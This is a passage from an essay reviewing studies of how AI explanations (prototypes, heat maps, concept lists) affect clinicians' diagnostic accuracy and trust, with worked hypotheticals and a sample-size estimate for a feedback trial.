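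Four of the six also wanted more information for real diagnoses. In particular, the classifier ignored the nodule's location in the lung, which radiologists use to tell nodules apart. This is useful "add a concept" feedback, and it came from an interview rather than through the software.

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, found that the type of explanation given with AI advice affected doctors' diagnoses and trust even when the doctors were unaware of the effect. According to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated assistant that was about as accurate as an expert. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that, in this study, doctors who saw explanations pointing to local features of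 the X-ray were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than doctors who saw prototypes.

This result seems unfavourable to prototypes, but it may not apply to part-prototype networks, which show the matching region of the new image as well as the prototype. The comparison also does not show whether either kind of explanation is better than advice alone. Because the assistant was simulated, the doctors had no working model to correct.

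In a release from RSNA, the radiology society that publishes the journal, one of the study's researchers warns against relying too much on the computer and asks developers to consider how each type of explanation affects reliance. That seems right, and it applies as much to the choice between a heat map, a concept list and a row of prototypes as to the model's accuracy.

Lay people may be easier to persuade than doctors. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in which both groups assessed skin conditions. Every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a large language model were especially persuasive. The study's title calls the effects on clinicians and lay people divergent, which is one more reason not to assume that results from crowd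 workers apply in a clinic.

Some explanations seem to help clinicians find errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, published in 2026, reports interviews with radiologists who used three kinds of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. They most trusted the kind that followed clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort. Another kind let them check individual lesions, and their confidence fell when it revealed a mistake, which is a good sign for a high-stakes classifier.

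### Confidence without better decisions

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested AICare, an interactive assistant that does not accept corrections, with 16 clinicians who treat kidney disease or work in obstetrics. The clinicians were significantly more confident in their diagnoses with the assistant than without it (p = 0.018), but not significantly more accurate. They rated their trust in it at 5.18 out of 7.

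The paper attributes some of this trust to features that let clinicians check whether the factors behind a prediction fit what doctors know about the disease. It presents clinicians' ability to "decouple their confidence from the model's raw accuracy" as an advantage. Read charitably, this means doctors should judge each prediction by its reasons instead of relying on the model's average accuracy. Doctors who did this well should make better diagnoses, but the study found no clear improvement. With only sixteen participants, it could easily have missed a small one. It also compared assisted diagnosis with unassisted diagnosis, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the interactive features.

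Results in the wider literature are equally mixed. In 2026, the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. Of ten studies on attitudes such as trust, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. Some of the decreases were desirable, as the review notes, because they occurred when the AI explained incorrect advice.

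An older review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Much of that evidence is self-reported, so it doesn't show whether clinicians followed the right advice. In one study, researchers asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations would increase their trust. In another, 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that explanations had increased theirs.

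For *Towards HCXAI* (2026), Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41 about what would make them trust AI. Respondents wanted explanations, but ranked clinical validation and the risk of bias above them. The survey was small and measured stated preferences. Still, the ranking is sensible, because a validation study on the hospital's own patients is better evidence of whether to rely on a classifier than a convincing explanation of one case.

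It is also unclear who benefits. In the melanoma study of 2024, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin with a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from explanations, and accuracy fell most in a group who rarely used it. The 2025 study found no relation between benefit and years of experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research from 2023 in which the least experienced gained most and experts did not gain significantly. These studies measured experience in different ways and used different explanations, so their results may not conflict. For now, a hospital can't assume that prototypes will help its specialists more than its trainees, or the reverse.

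### If clinicians could correct the model

None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians either to correct a model's prototypes or concepts or to leave them unchanged, so they can't show whether giving feedback leads to better decisions. The work that does involve feedback mostly measures something other than decision quality.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a prototype network for skin lesions that learns from non-experts' feedback. The network reportedly diagnoses lesions better than black-box models, but this result doesn't show whether doctors using it decide better. The Proto-RSet team likewise measured the accuracy of a skin-lesion classifier, which they had edited themselves. The expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* comes closer to testing decisions made with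 a model, because experts changed concept values while working with one, though often for reasons other than correcting errors.

A better classifier doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose that rejecting some bad prototypes raises the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the dermatologist from the start of this section still follows right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time, her own accuracy rises from 80% to 82.5%. But finding the bad prototypes may have made her as wary as her colleague, who follows right advice 75% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. She would then be correct only about 73% of the time, which is worse than before the classifier improved.

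Reviewing prototypes could also help her without any change to the classifier. If she learns that it is unreliable on photographs with coloured patches, she can ignore it on those and follow it elsewhere. If that cut the share of wrong advice she follows from 60% to 40%, while she still followed right advice 90% of the time, she would be correct in 84% of cases and more accurate than the classifier. Her colleagues, who never saw the prototypes, wouldn't benefit unless someone told them about the patches.

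Nobody knows which of these outcomes is typical. The three-group experiment on trust from the previous section could show which, provided the participants also diagnosed new cases afterwards. Researchers would have to give every group advice from the same version of the classifier on these cases to measure the effect of giving feedback. To measure the effect of the correction itself, they would give clinicians who took no part in the review either the original or the corrected version, without telling them which.

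Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of those above. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow, it would need about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If one piece of advice in five is wrong, that means about 1,900 diagnoses per group, or 120 doctors reading 16 cases each. The true number would be higher because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Including more cases with wrong advice would reduce the number of diagnoses needed, but doctors who meet errors in half the cases will soon become warier than they would be at work.

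Decisions would be even harder to score outside medicine. A biopsy can show whether a dermatologist was right to call a lesion benign, but a bank rarely learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, or an employer how a rejected candidate would have performed. A trial with loan officers or recruiters would have to use past cases with known outcomes, which leaves out most rejected applicants.
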